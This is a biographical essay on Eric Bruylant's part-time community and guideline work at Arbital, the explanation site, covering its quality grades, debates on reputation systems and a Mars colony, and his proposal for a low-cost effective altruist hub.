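# Eric Bruylant's work on Arbital and on a low-cost hub for effective altruists

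## What Arbital was and what Eric Bruylant did there

Arbital was a website where a small staff and volunteers tried to explain difficult subjects better than Wikipedia or a textbook does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the idea. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, began building it in January 2015 and was closing the company down three years later. Eric Bruylant worked there part time, helping run the community of volunteer writers and drafting guidelines for them. He also proposed a low-cost place where people working on global problems could live and work together.

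Most of the inside account of Arbital comes from Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018) and the many comments under it. Andreev wrote it at least a year after most of the events and warned that his dates were fuzzy, though Yudkowsky and two former colleagues had reviewed the text. Two people called Eric worked on Arbital. After introducing Eric Rogstad, a full-time member of the team, Andreev calls him just "Eric", but he uses Bruylant's surname. So the Eric who argues over strategy and leaves in 2017 is Rogstad.

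### The plan

In *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been trying to explain complicated subjects since the age of 15 and had failed more often than he succeeded. He partly blamed his tools, which were long essays and later chains of linked blog posts. He thought the web in general was poor at teaching concepts, even though you can look up facts like the population of Melbourne on Wikipedia. According to Arbital's statement of its medium-term goals, a reader who clicks blindly on an unfamiliar word lands on a whole new page and has to start again from there. The only systematic remedy was a series of college courses, each of which assumes the one before.

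Arbital gave each concept its own page and used software to put the pages in order. A page could have "requisites", which were other pages that it taught or that a reader needed to know first. The site would use these, and what a reader already knew, to assemble a sequence of pages for that reader. A page could also have several "lenses", which were versions of the same topic for different audiences. Readers could hover over a link to see a short summary without leaving the page.

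Andreev turned the project down when Yudkowsky first pitched it in the summer of 2014. He had looked into earlier attempts to map knowledge and found "a huge graveyard". He changed his mind the following January, partly because of Yudkowsky's track record and partly because the worst case, a tool useful only to Yudkowsky, didn't seem so bad. Yudkowsky supplied the vision and the design, and Andreev wrote all the code.

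Andreev didn't grasp the whole plan until about the summer of 2015. It addressed five problems, roughly in order. The first was explanations, and the second was debate, with high-quality discussion of each topic in one place. The third was notifying readers and writers about whatever concerned them. The fourth was rating, or how the software could distinguish good pages and comments from bad ones when people were trying to game it. The fifth was karma, which meant scoring the users themselves, deciding what a good score would let them do, and working out whether standing in mathematics should count for anything in a field like art. Yudkowsky set out the design that year in a 55-page document. Andreev later guessed that the team had built perhaps 15% of it.

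### Why mathematics

The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they worried that a site with only AI safety material, most of it by Yudkowsky, would look like one man's project. They doubted that the public would use such a site widely or accept its claims. Covering mathematics was a way to become a respected general reference first. Early in 2016, in the company blog post *Some men just want to watch the world learn*, Arbital added mathematics as an official domain alongside value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. Around April, Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined, and mathematics became the main topic. By August, the site's description of itself, signed by Andreev (2015) in *Arbital*, was "the place for crowdsourced, intuitive math explanations".

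People liked the idea when the team described it, but Andreev took some time to realize that nearly all of them wanted to read such explanations and almost none would spend the time writing them. The team invited contributors one by one and held a writing party. Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!* reported that the party had snacks, math jokes and "lots of typing". Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, wrote one on logarithms. Many readers loved the Bayes guide, though Andreev could not tell whether this was because of Arbital's format or Yudkowsky's prose.

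At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers, each adding a few pages a week. Andreev recalled 50 to 200 readers a day, most of them redirected from an older Bayes guide by Yudkowsky. In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. These numbers were tiny for a site intended to succeed Wikipedia, and the small scale also hampered the engineering. The team spent months tuning the requisites system on about 30 pages, too few to settle its internal arguments about how the system should behave.

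### Bruylant's part

In the body of the postmortem, Andreev mentions Bruylant's work in one clause, writing that the team had a channel on Slack, a group-chat service, "where with Eric Bruylant's help we built a small community". According to a comment further down, Bruylant worked part time on the Slack channel, the writing guidelines and similar things. He had earlier worked with the Wikipedia community and other forums, which Andreev thought was the right experience for the job. The channel seems to have been one of the happier parts of 2016, and the regular writers spent a lot of time there and enjoyed the company.

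In the surviving guidelines, *Contributing to Arbital*, first posted on 15 June, Bruylant (2016) directed newcomers to the home page, which listed the missing pages that other pages linked to most. Bruylant asked writers to take particular care over the summary, because readers saw it when they hovered over a link. Anyone who didn't want to write could flag an error or press a button marked "Say what?" to request a gentler version of a page. An author's original text would stay in the edit history, but Bruylant warned that other editors were very likely to change the public page and that authors "should not expect to have the final say".

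Under Arbital's guide for authors, any logged-in user could create a page, which stayed unlisted until the author submitted it to the mathematics domain. The site's mathematics community then reviewed it, probably asked for changes, and made it public. After a few good edits, a contributor gained trusted status and could edit most pages directly, though a review team still checked the changes.

It is harder to say how much of this apparatus was Bruylant's work. An archive index of Arbital pages lists several more housekeeping pages under Bruylant's name, including one on what content was wanted for the site and a list of candidates for one grade on its quality scale. But the index is an unreliable guide to authorship, because it also lists *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, a first-person essay by Yudkowsky, under Bruylant's name. A credit there may only mean that Bruylant created or maintained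 the page.

By the end of 2016, Bruylant was on the Arbital team. *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016), a statement on the site's future, lists the team as Andreev, Rogstad, Zolayvar and Bruylant. It also mentions three full-time engineers, so Bruylant was presumably the fourth, part-time member.

### The argument over community design

The sharpest criticism of this side of Arbital came from a commenter on the postmortem who had been the seventh registered user of the Czech Wikipedia and a founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter. The commenter had since watched a series of would-be rivals to Wikipedia, expecting each to fail. The commenter called it "complete nonsense" that a random crowd of visitors writes Wikipedia, and said that dedicated volunteers write it, in a community with an internal hierarchy, social rewards, and real power for those who rise.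 Much of the early Czech work had gone into translating documents on community norms and setting up ways to resolve disputes. In the commenter's view, editors keep going from day to day because they get feedback from other committed people, see others build on their edits, and gain influence in the community. The commenter saw in Andreev's account an "almost complete lack of 'community design'" and of thought about what motivates editors, and considered this a separate matter from acquiring users.

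Andreev answered that the team had done some work on community design, which he identified as Bruylant's. He then largely conceded the point, saying "overall I agree with your sentiment."

That seems about right, although "almost complete lack" is too strong. The critic was judging from a postmortem that hardly mentions the review process, the trusted status or the guidelines, which are the sort of thing the Czech volunteers had spent their time on. The charge about motivation is much harder to answer, because Arbital had rules for people who had already decided to write but gave people few reasons to do so.

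Another commenter, who wrote readily for the question-and-answer site Math StackExchange, said the Arbital team had asked them in 2016 to contribute mathematics, but they made at most a few minor edits. On StackExchange, the commenter explained, somebody asks a question, you answer it, and thanks and votes soon follow. You don't have to choose a topic, and you can see what is confusing the person. To the commenter, writing for Arbital looked more like writing for Wikipedia, with no credit and no particular reader in mind.

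The modular format made the problem worse. Anyone who wrote a few pages of a sequence depended on other people's pages being clear and had to fit their framing. Writing the whole sequence meant holding all the earlier pages in mind while imagining an abstract audience. Being asked to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie would have felt quite different.

Bruylant could change very little of this. The contributing guide encouraged readers to give a page a thumbs up "to brighten the author's day", but that was no substitute for a reader who was waiting for an answer. The obvious alternative was to pay writers. In a comment under an earlier status report, *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev (2017) said the team had considered this, but he did not think it would scale, since a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. One reader replied that the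 money need only pay for a first wave of popular pages, which would then draw in volunteers, but nobody tried this.

Yudkowsky blamed Arbital's problems on what the team had left unbuilt. When a commenter remarked that Arbital seemed to have no good story about incentives, he replied that he had designed a solution from the start and that it "didn't get implemented in time". He added that he had never expected any version the team actually built to attract many users, and that he had said so. Neither comment describes the design, but it probably relied on rating and karma. If so, the order of the plan was itself a problem, because the first step needed writers and the rewards for them came last. One commenter found it odd that such important features had been delayed by years, and another pointed out that a project with time to change direction had time to build them. Yudkowsky's claim is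 hard to test now because nobody ever ran the version he had in mind.

Access was also a problem. Readers of the 2017 report complained that they had thought the site was invite-only, or had tried to register and failed. Ordinary users could only propose comments, which the page's owner had to approve. Andreev said the team had worried about trolls "somewhat prematurely" and had probably made a mistake about openness, though he wasn't sure when or how. He thought the larger problem was that the team had never decided what it wanted users to do once they arrived.

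### Claims, closure and the move to LessWrong

By August 2016 the team knew that things were going badly. They relied on Yudkowsky for decisions about features and often couldn't proceed until he made them. Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar took over those decisions and, after about a month of deliberation, dropped explanations and moved on to the second problem, debate.

The new design centred on claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Readers could record a probability for the claim or mark how far they agreed with it. A blogger would write a post on Arbital and make a claim page for each proposition it discussed. Readers could then see where people agreed and disagreed, and other writers could reuse a claim in their own posts, which kept the votes and discussion in one place. Andreev later called this part "moderately successful".

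The team was now aiming at the audience of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and was then in decline. In a post on discussion as its "next pillar", which the archive index credits to Bruylant, Arbital denied that replacing LessWrong was an explicit goal. But in another announcement, alexei and Eric B gave their "best guess" that LessWrong would eventually become an archive and Arbital its official replacement.

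At the start of 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. He came back convinced that people wanted better online debate but, as with better mathematics, wanted others to produce it. He now preferred to build a good blogging tool, since people already blogged, and to improve the conversation once they were using it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan. They left after discussions that Anna Salamon, an adviser to the company, helped mediate. Andreev does not say when Bruylant's part-time work ended. The contributing guide was last updated on 29 March 2017.

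Andreev spent the rest of that year working alone on "Arbital 2.0", which he described as Tumblr for mathematicians. He gave it up at the end of the year after a second spell of what he took to be burnout. When he published the postmortem on 30 January 2018, he was shutting the company down and handing its software to MIRI. By then he thought the original case for mathematics no longer held, because AI safety had become respectable enough to build for directly. If he ever returned to the field, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others who wrote about AI safety.

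The old site stayed online but deteriorated. In its last years, new users could not register, existing users could not log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. The LessWrong team eventually worked with MIRI to move the public pages into LessWrong's own wiki, including about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. Lenses became tabs, and claims returned as a working feature. The requisites and reading paths, which Andreev's team had worked so hard on in 2016, are read-only on the imported pages and cannot be added to new ones. The team also moved both statements about discussion, including the prediction that Arbital would replace LessWrong.

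## The rules Bruylant wrote and the arguments behind them

Most of Bruylant's rules date from the summer of 2016, when Arbital was still a mathematics site and needed a way to tell finished pages from half-finished ones. On 30 June, *Arbital quality* (Bruylant, 2016) set out a scale of seven grades, each of which was a tag on the page. Authors could request a review on Slack or by leaving a comment that tagged Bruylant.

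Most of the definitions below come from the grades' own pages, but those of the lowest three grades come from Arbital's *Meta tags*, a list of all the labels an editor could attach to a page.

| Grade | Meaning | Who could award it |
|---|---|---|
| Unassessed | Nobody has judged the page yet | Anyone |
| Stub | A very brief overview | Anyone |
| Start | A basic overview, perhaps with important gaps or problems of style | Anyone |
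| C-Class | Substantial and often useful, but it may skip significant areas or fail to get the idea across | Trusted editors |
| B-Class | Fairly comprehensive, with good prose and structure, but without detailed feedback from readers and reviewers | Domain moderators |
| A-Class | Comprehensive, intuitive and engaging, after detailed feedback from both groups | Domain moderators |
| Featured | Chosen for promotion; generally of A-Class quality and part of a full guide | Team Arbital, the site's small staff |

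Suppose a volunteer starts a page on the derivative, which measures how fast one quantity changes as another does. A sentence or two saying this makes the page a stub. Adding a formula and a worked example makes it a Start page, which Arbital's *C-Class* describes as fit for editors to look at rather than readers. The volunteer then adds the rules for common functions, and a trusted editor marks the page C-Class. Students can now find it somewhat useful, even if the part about limits confuses half of them.

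To reach B-Class, a page has to meet the six criteria in Arbital's *B-Class*. It must cover the major areas without significant errors, read fairly well, keep related ideas together, use jargon and notation suited to a definite audience, work for someone trying to learn the subject, and have good summaries. It also has to follow the site's style guide. In *Style guidelines*, Andreev (2015) asked for a conversational tone, "we" but never "I", and pages that were mostly one to five screens long. Bruylant contributed a rule against putting a header on the opening section, because one there produced useless automatic summaries.

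The criteria for A-Class were much the same six, held to a higher standard. The main difference was that *A-Class* (Eric B, 2016) required detailed feedback from the target audience and from reviewers who understood the topic well. ("Eric B" is Bruylant's display name on LessWrong.) If the derivative page was for readers at Math 0 or Math 1, Arbital's lowest levels of mathematical background, the author should show it to friends. For more advanced readers, the author should ask on Slack. Team Arbital might then pick the page for "promotion and widespread circulation" (Eric B and Yudkowsky, 2016, *Featured*).

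Several of the grade names came from Wikipedia, but Bruylant warned Wikipedia editors not to expect the grades to be equivalent. Wikipedia's content assessment guideline lets anyone give an article any grade below "good article", and the grade mainly reflects how factually complete the article is. Arbital restricted who could assign grades from C-Class upwards, and gave far more weight to whether a reader would learn something. A complete and accurate article that baffled its audience could stay at C-Class indefinitely. This was the right standard for a site that existed to explain things, but it was hard to meet because each A-Class page needed test readers as well as expert reviewers, and the site had few regular writers.

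### Pages that fit no grade

Rogstad asked in the comments whether tags outside the scale also counted as assessments of quality. Bruylant didn't have a full answer for proofs, lists and formal definitions, which can do their job perfectly without explaining anything to a beginner. If moderators gave them high grades, they would dominate the lists of high-quality pages and people would take them for good explanations. If they got low grades, "pages which do their job correctly are flagged as needing attention indefinitely". Bruylant mentioned some ideas for getting around this tradeoff but had not worked them out.

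The problem was that a single scale measured both how finished a page was and how well it taught. A correct five-line definition of a group, the algebraic structure that captures symmetry, is finished but would be little help to someone learning algebra. Malcolm Ocean, another commenter, made a related distinction between pages that explain an existing idea, like Arbital's mathematics pages, and pages that are the original source of one, like some of its AI safety material. Ocean thought the site should record which kind each page was.

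Bruylant seems to have found a partial fix. The scale on the Featured page, last updated on 4 August 2016, has the original seven grades. The one on the A-Class page, last updated on 20 August, has an eighth, "Formal definition", between Unassessed and Stub. The new grade is low on the scale, but its description in the list of tags doesn't end with an appeal to expand or improve the page, as those for Stub and Start do. So a definition could be labelled without being rated as a good explanation or marked as needing work. Proofs and lists did not get their own grades.

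### What to write, and how to behave

Arbital wanted definitions. Nine days before posting the scale, Bruylant (2016) told prospective writers in *Arbital scope* what the site was looking for. A list that Rogstad quoted in the comments has five items: summaries, formal definitions, single-page explanations with lenses for different backgrounds, multi-page guides, and annotated links to good explanations elsewhere. Bruylant advised people who knew a topic to work on pages that existing guides linked to, since more readers would find them.

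The rules limited Arbital fairly strictly to mathematics at first. Theoretical computer science was welcome because much of it is mathematics. The history of mathematical ideas, biographies of mathematicians and applied mathematics in fields like economics had to wait, because Bruylant thought they were more likely to cause controversy. Physical science, health, effective altruism and e-sports would come later, once the site had the features and community to support them. Users could still draft pages on any of these topics. The drafts would not appear in other people's search results, but the team would not delete them unless they were illegal, spam or against Arbital policy.

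The page changed after Rogstad criticized it. He quoted a version in which theoretical computer science was welcome "though not prioritized" and asked why it shouldn't be on a relatively equal footing; the later text drops the qualification. He asked what it meant to call pages linked from guides a higher priority, and the later text gives the reason about readers. His request for concrete examples of future topics probably led to the list that ends in e-sports. He also suggested that a narrower goal would be more believable than the opening ambition to become "the best place online to learn math", but that ambition stayed in the text.

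*Arbital practices*, a page by Eric B and Yudkowsky, collected "widely endorsed norms, rules, and heuristics" for discussing, debating and editing. It kept accepted norms apart from proposed ones, and most proposals had their own pages below the main one. Contributors were therefore supposed to follow the accepted norms and argue for changes in the open. Because several people edited the page, it is hard to credit any particular norm to Bruylant. Two examples of proposals are the claims attached to the December 2016 draft by alexei and Eric B. One was that Arbital's norms should encourage nitpicking, and the other was that the site should enforce rules of conduct but not require members to hold particular beliefs.

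### Reputation or evidence

After the turn to debate, the arguments were more about what the software should do. Bruylant's side is in *All of Eric B's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's collection of the imported comments. Arbital's *By Likes*, an archive index, gives the full name "Eric Bruylant" for several of the same comments, including the long one about Reddit below, so the "Eric B" account is his.

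On 8 January 2017, Arbital user Andrea Gallagher argued in *Scalable ways to associate evidence (pro or con) with claims* (Gallagher, 2017) that attaching evidence to claims would do more for accuracy than complex voting and reputation systems. Gallagher cared less about comments than about whether someone could produce evidence, and wanted some way to sum up that evidence, where each piece could be strong or weak and could have further evidence beneath it.

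Bruylant disagreed and was highly confident. A reputation system weights users' votes and posts by their record, and Bruylant thought a good one was "essentially necessary to scale while maintaining quality". Gallagher replied that reputation was necessary but not sufficient, and asked how Arbital would differ from Reddit or Stack Exchange without tools for structuring arguments.

In Bruylant's view, neither Reddit nor Stack Exchange had a good enough reputation system. Reddit gives new users the same weight as trusted, long-standing members, and doesn't use an author's history to estimate the quality of a post. Bruylant called this "the simplest thing which could barely work". A community that grows under this system has to rely heavily on its moderators and can't resist certain kinds of attack. Reddit is also hard to browse by topic, so its discussions fade away instead of leaving something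 people can use and continue. Stack Exchange does a little better, because users have to show they can engage productively before their votes count. But it is built around questions and answers, which Bruylant thought was a poor format for long discussions aimed at finding the truth.

Bruylant considered tools for structuring arguments "an optional bonus", but thought it essential to give people reason to expect that good work would reach more readers, particularly those who most needed it. Bruylant had already spent time on this problem, working out how karma could function on wikis.

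Others in the thread gave Bruylant some support. Andreev pointed out that somebody still has to decide whether a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim, and by how much. He couldn't picture a good way to do this that wasn't basically a reputation system. He added that some evidence doesn't fall clearly on either side, such as the relation of general relativity to Newtonian physics. Ben Pace suspected that a few key people move a whole field forward, so it's important to know who they are. But he also saw the appeal of raising the quality of evidence for everyone, and weakly agreed with Gallagher.

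In the thread under *Scalable ways to associate evidence pro or con with claims*, Gallagher conceded that the comparison with reputation systems had been a mistake and that users would have to vote at least on the lowest level of evidence. Gallagher still argued that work on structured discussion should achieve more, because hardly anyone had explored it, while voting systems are well known and hard to perfect. In *Why argument structure is important*, Gallagher then quoted Bruylant's answer and proposed combining Stack Exchange's reputation system with a better format than questions and answers. Gallagher thought that voting alone has little influence on a complicated debate when tribal loyalty and confirmation bias are at work.

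By the end they disagreed mainly about what to build first. Bruylant had the better case for Arbital in particular, because too few people had been willing to write for the site and Bruylant was asking what would make writing worthwhile. Still, a reputation system needs plenty of votes and posts, and Arbital had few of either.

### The colony and the warm scarf

Rogstad had posted the claim that an off-Earth colony would be, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "about as useful as a warm scarf" for reducing existential risk from AI (the threat it poses to humanity's survival or long-term future). Nearly everyone agreed, but Bruylant, in *Neat, I'm a contrarian*, reported a credence "about 80% different from everyone else's". If that means 80 percentage points, Bruylant gave the claim at most a 20% chance and the others gave it at least 80%.

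Bruylant accepted that a colony would offer essentially no protection from a hostile superintelligence. The argument was that it might improve the odds of building a safe AI in the first place:

- Technological progress and the ability to coordinate both depend on something like the density of very capable people working under tolerable incentives.
- A colony whose members had each paid half a million dollars to reach Mars, and which designed its institutions from scratch, could be unusually dense in such people and hard to dilute.
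- If there was enough time to build a self-sustaining colony before advanced AI arrived, the first AI able to improve itself repeatedly had a good chance of being built there.
- People selected in this way, and used to tackling hard problems together, would be more likely to coordinate on safety than teams on Earth.

Bruylant did not endorse a colony as a sane use of money because Bruylant did not expect there to be enough time. Bruylant offered two replacement claims, that there are currently much better ways to reduce the risk from AI than funding colonies (at about 96%) and that colonies are unlikely to be well enough established in time (at about 77%).

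Andreev objected that the community could get most of the same benefits by moving to a country other than the United States, which was the subject of another claim on the site. He also doubted that people capable of designing advanced AI would go to Mars at all, since even Elon Musk had said he would wait until the trip was very safe. Bruylant conceded that the second objection might well be right, and that a successor to Silicon Valley on Earth could have network effects strong enough to keep such people there. He guessed that moving to another country would usually miss some of the benefit because it would select different people. Even if it captured all of the benefit, he argued, both options would still be far better than a scarf.

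Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also remarked that the scarf set a low bar, and thought a colony might help indirectly by improving institutions. The argument for the colony itself is speculative. Choosing people who are willing to spend half a million dollars on a trip to Mars selects for money and an appetite for danger at least as much as for skill in AI safety, and Bruylant gave no evidence that this selection would help.

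But much of the 80-point gap came from the wording. Bruylant was thinking of a self-sustaining civilization of a million people, and expected an early colony to be no use for directing AI research. If the claim had said that an *early-stage* colony would be very unlikely to help, Bruylant would have switched sides. Bruylant had very different credences on the "handful of claims" that the existing wording could be taken as, and thought the same of every other claim on the site. The replacements were also ambiguous, since a 77% credence that something "is unlikely" could mean a 77% chance that it won't happen or 77% confidence that its probability is low.

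Bruylant's remedy was a queue in which people would ask questions about a new claim and clarify its meaning before anyone could vote. In another exchange, Zolayvar wanted to refine a claim, and Bruylant explained why changing one after voting had opened was awkward. If the author could edit the text, Bruylant might appear to have given a credence to a statement without ever having seen it. If each edit erased the votes, people would lose the credences they had recorded. Bruylant suggested posting a replacement claim and notifying everyone who had marked the old one.

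Bruylant put the queue up for a vote in *A clarification period for claims is net positive for Arbital*, listing more careful definitions among the advantages and an annoying delay among the disadvantages. He also noted that edits during the period could break people's expectations or invite abuse, and that replacements would multiply the variants of a claim. A companion claim was that claims are significantly more useful when they are fairly well specified. In the footnotes, "significantly" meant at least 30% more valuable to people sharing their models of the world, and "fairly well specified" meant a standard less precise than Lojban, a language constructed to be logically unambiguous.

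### Announcing the change of direction

Bruylant paid the same attention to wording in the draft announcement of the move to discussion, which Andreev seems to have written first. Many of the comments asked for a gentler tone. Bruylant suggested replacing "dictate" with something like "facilitate", and encouraging betting instead of demanding it. Bruylant also thought a passage on giving power to administrators and experts needed "some cushioning", so that readers would expect helpful, approachable staff and a site that quickly recognized valuable newcomers, not a dictatorial staff and arrogant experts. This fits the case for reputation systems, which also give some people more influence than others.

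Bruylant's most consequential advice was about how to present Arbital's work on mathematics. Bruylant would have told the story "fairly differently" and thought that presenting the period as "not-a-failure" was "pretty important PR-wise". Arbital had a good amount of mathematical content, and the work had let the team test its wiki features and get feedback on an uncontroversial subject. Bruylant also wanted to present discussion as another part of an existing vision and to avoid the word "pivot".

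Much of this made it into the text. In the surviving draft, alexei and Eric B describe mathematics as a first goal that laid the foundations for a wiki and taught the team to work together. Arbital's later announcement goes further, calling discussion the next of many "pillars", and does not mention mathematics. It also adopts Bruylant's argument about incentives, predicting that people will create more excellent content if a system reliably promotes it. Possible methods include trust metrics inspired by Stack Exchange. The guess about replacing LessWrong became an offer to import the forum's archives if its community wanted to move, which was closer to the humble tone Bruylant had recommended.

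Bruylant's account of the change was accurate, but it left out the shortage of writers, which was why the team moved on when it did. Prospective early adopters of a discussion site would have wanted to know that. Debate had been in Yudkowsky's plan from the start, and "This is not really how I saw math" suggests that Bruylant believed the account as well as thinking it good publicity. Bruylant apparently expected the team to return to the wiki, and told someone who had asked for a feature that it would be among the earlier ones added when they did, but the team never got that far.

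## The proposal for a low-cost hub, and later work

Members of the effective altruism movement try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then fund them or work on them. The movement's main communities had formed in expensive places like Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. People who wanted to work on global problems without a salary found it hard to live near others doing the same and still make their savings last. Bruylant wanted to start a hub somewhere cheap.

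Bruylant set out the idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably in the spring of 2016. One commenter planned to move that summer, and a Brazilian reader gave an exchange rate of 3.5 reais to the dollar, which fits the spring of 2016 but not the spring of 2015. Bruylant didn't expect to be able to move himself for at least six months, so he lost little by spending time on planning.

The first step was a shared spreadsheet of countries. Anyone with a few spare minutes could look up an answer and fill in an empty box. Bruylant and a collaborator also drafted a survey to find out who was interested and what they wanted. Once they had a list of names and a location, the organizers would look for funding, visit the place and choose a building. Bruylant preferred to buy a hotel and convert it into shared living and working space.

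Bruylant thought a founding group of perhaps 4 to 10 people could move in together and prepare the building. More would follow, and he expected the hub to start attracting people from all over the world once it had around 15 to 30 residents. Those who wanted more independence could rent nearby. Most people would visit for three months to a year while working on something specific.

Bruylant wanted a building with people already in it so that newcomers would have somewhere safe to arrive. Naming a city and inviting everyone to go there would have been easier, but he worried that a group formed that way would stay small or drift apart.

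### Objections to the hub

One commenter pointed out that most of the United States is cheap, and mentioned a Victorian mansion nearby with more than 40 rooms, for sale for $500,000. Bruylant thought this was worth exploring but expected food, hired help and the building to cost significantly more than in a low-cost country. The US also makes it hard for foreigners to stay, and its cheapest towns tend to be far from major cities. He added that residents would mostly deal with each other and with people online, so being in a developed country might be less of an advantage than people imagined.

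Another commenter replied that this didn't show a low-cost hub would be better than another expensive one. Bruylant agreed. He was claiming only that the movement should have at least one low-cost hub. That claim is much easier to defend, although the point about visas counts mainly against the US, not rich countries in general.

A third commenter thought the existing hubs were expensive because cities that are open to new ideas attract many other people as well as effective altruists, which pushes up rents. A group that moved somewhere without that culture would have to build its own. Bruylant saw the problem similarly but was more optimistic, because the hub would bring in people who already shared the ideas and wouldn't need to spread them locally. He accepted that at first it would suit only people who were happy with a small social circle.

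The most practical criticism came from a commenter who was ready to move within months and thought a long search for the best country would lead to "analysis paralysis". The commenter suggested three phases. People who could leave soon would try different places and report back, then everyone would concentrate on one or a few of the best, and they would invest in shared buildings only once more than 15 people were there. Bruylant thought this made sense in general, but worried that the early movers might try three or four places and settle on the best of them when research pointed to somewhere significantly better. In that case he wanted to visit the other candidates first.

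Commenters also suggested asking people to commit to moving if enough others did. They modeled this on the Free State Project, a campaign to get libertarians to move to a single US state. Bruylant wanted this kind of commitment, and added a survey question about how large a community people would be happy to move into. One commenter advised using personal correspondence for the first 20 or so people, and later a public form with a threshold of 50 or 500. The commenter warned that by then the organizers would be "overtly founding a new radical activist community" and would need to be good at public relations.

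Bruylant replied that he had in mind a hub for technology, startups and research, with no focus on influencing the host country. He conceded that outsiders might see it differently and asked for help with presentation. Someone suggested choosing a place that would benefit from the newcomers, such as a poor area that needed outside income. Bruylant said he would use this only as a tiebreaker, because he expected the hub residents' work to matter far more than their local impact. He may be right, but local people have less reason to welcome a group of foreigners if they gain little from it.

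Bruylant also tried to make room in the movement for people who give time instead of money. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge a share of their income to effective charities. Bruylant considered the organization good on balance, but he hesitated to sign because he thought the pledge separated donors from people who improve the world in other ways. Someone there had told him that his plans were within the spirit of the pledge, but he wanted one he could keep to the letter. He suggested letting people customize a pledge or choose from several. In his own draft, he committed all his time and money beyond what he needed to keep himself and those close to him healthy, productive and stable. This is a much larger commitment than a fixed percentage, but it is also much harder to check because the person pledging decides how much is needed.

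### The Accelerator Project

By early 2017 Bruylant was working on a more ambitious version. Arbital's *Accelerator Project* described a low-cost place where "high-potential individuals" would spend a few months becoming more stable, productive and better connected. The starting point was a three-month version of the workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for thinking and planning. It would be less intense, and residents would learn techniques from each other when they needed them for their work. The page directed readers to a separate project if they just wanted to get people to move to a cheaper city.

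Bruylant wrote at least part of the project's material. The archive index on Arbital credits him with the home page, an imaginary tour and an essay on location. The index is unreliable about authorship, but the home page also presents the tour as Eric's model of the project, and the FAQ gives Bruylant's email address as Eric's. Someone else may have written the FAQ and the timeline, since both refer to Eric in the third person.

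The case for the project was that effective altruism was good at recruiting capable people but bad at helping them become useful. Bruylant had just been to a conference in Oxford where, by his estimate, about a third of the people he spoke to wanted to work on existential risk but had no likely way to gain the knowledge they needed. Some planned to spend years studying a vaguely related subject. The major organizations were too busy to train them, and the cities with the right atmosphere were the most expensive to live in. Bruylant's argument for a Mars colony also rested on the value of bringing capable people together.

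Arbital's *A whirlwind tour* describes the hub as it might be a year after the founders move in. New residents arrive in batches and stay for one to six months. Each has two mentors, and a facilitator helps them assess their skills and decide what to work on. The hub has a silent workspace with unlimited coffee. Every few weeks, residents give five-minute talks on their progress.

Residents pay a very low rent from savings or remote work. One of the new arrivals has neither, and so spends half of their productive hours working for food and board. The jobs include:

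- cooking the shared meals
- showing newcomers around
- repairing abandoned buildings
- putting up hexayurts, which are simple shelters made from flat panels
- driving to the nearest city for supplies

Paid long-term residents organize this work and do whatever is left over.

This is a good deal for someone who would otherwise spend every working hour earning enough to live on. It also means the people with the least money make the slowest progress on what they came to do.

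The tour assumed that people would clash and set out four responses in advance: mediation, a period of separation, a calm intervention about someone's behaviour, and exclusion for people who persistently did more harm than good. Instead of committees, "designated dictators" would make decisions, each for one area. Bruylant had been more careful with the word "dictator" when he edited Arbital's announcement.

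In *Who needs civilization?*, an essay on Arbital, Bruylant argued for a site near a city but not in one, though most people he had talked to thought city life was essential. He doubted that the project could afford a safe city building with room for 20 to 50 people, but an abandoned village or a financially troubled commune seemed affordable. He reasoned that even if a room cost only $50 a month, cutting that to $25 would let a philanthropist sponsor twice as many people, ignoring food costs. The essay is unfinished, and its section on isolation, the obvious drawback, is empty.

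The organizers planned to buy the site outright. According to Arbital's *Accelerator FAQ*, several founders were putting in significant amounts of their own money, and philanthropists had shown interest. Crowdfunding would supply some of the rest. Donors would receive "rent tokens", which could cover a resident's rent but not food or utilities. The FAQ's paragraph on funding ends mid-sentence.

The leading candidates for the site were in the Canary Islands, where several people were already looking around. Ireland and a few other places were still being considered. The commenter who warned about analysis paralysis had listed six places popular with remote workers, including Las Palmas in the Canary Islands. A year of research had therefore led to a region already represented on that list, although the project now needed a property to buy and not just a pleasant city to rent in.

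Arbital's *Path to Acceleration* listed plans for a public meetup on 25 March at the office of MIRI and CFAR, and a week-long gathering in the UK from 17 to 24 June. After that, the organizers would choose a country and a core team, set up a legal entity and approach funders. They hoped to move in at the start of 2018. In the FAQ on Arbital, the answer to whether this would really work was "Maybe, and it seems high value to try." The project's pages record no purchase or residents, and it is unclear how or when the effort ended.

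### The hotel in Blackpool

In 2018 Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who had invested successfully in cryptocurrency, opened the EA Hotel, which was much like the converted hotel in Bruylant's first plan. Slate Star Codex's *Practically-A-Book Review* reported that Colbourn paid £130,000 for a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a run-down seaside resort in northern England, and that the EA Hotel offered free room and board for up to two years to people working on effective altruist projects. The review does not mention Bruylant, and the resemblance alone is no reason to credit him with the idea.

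Colbourn avoided the hardest parts of Bruylant's plan by buying the building himself and funding the first year. He didn't need a founding group or a crowdfunding campaign, and didn't wait for critical mass. The hotel had three residents after a month or two, and 115 people had said in a Facebook poll that they were interested.

Colbourn's budget also casts doubt on Bruylant's emphasis on rent. It put total living costs as low as £475 per person a month (£5,700 a year), of which rent was about £45, so halving the rent would have saved only about 5%. In a building that cheap, nearly all the money goes on food, bills, staff and stipends, and rent tokens would have covered the smallest part of the cost.

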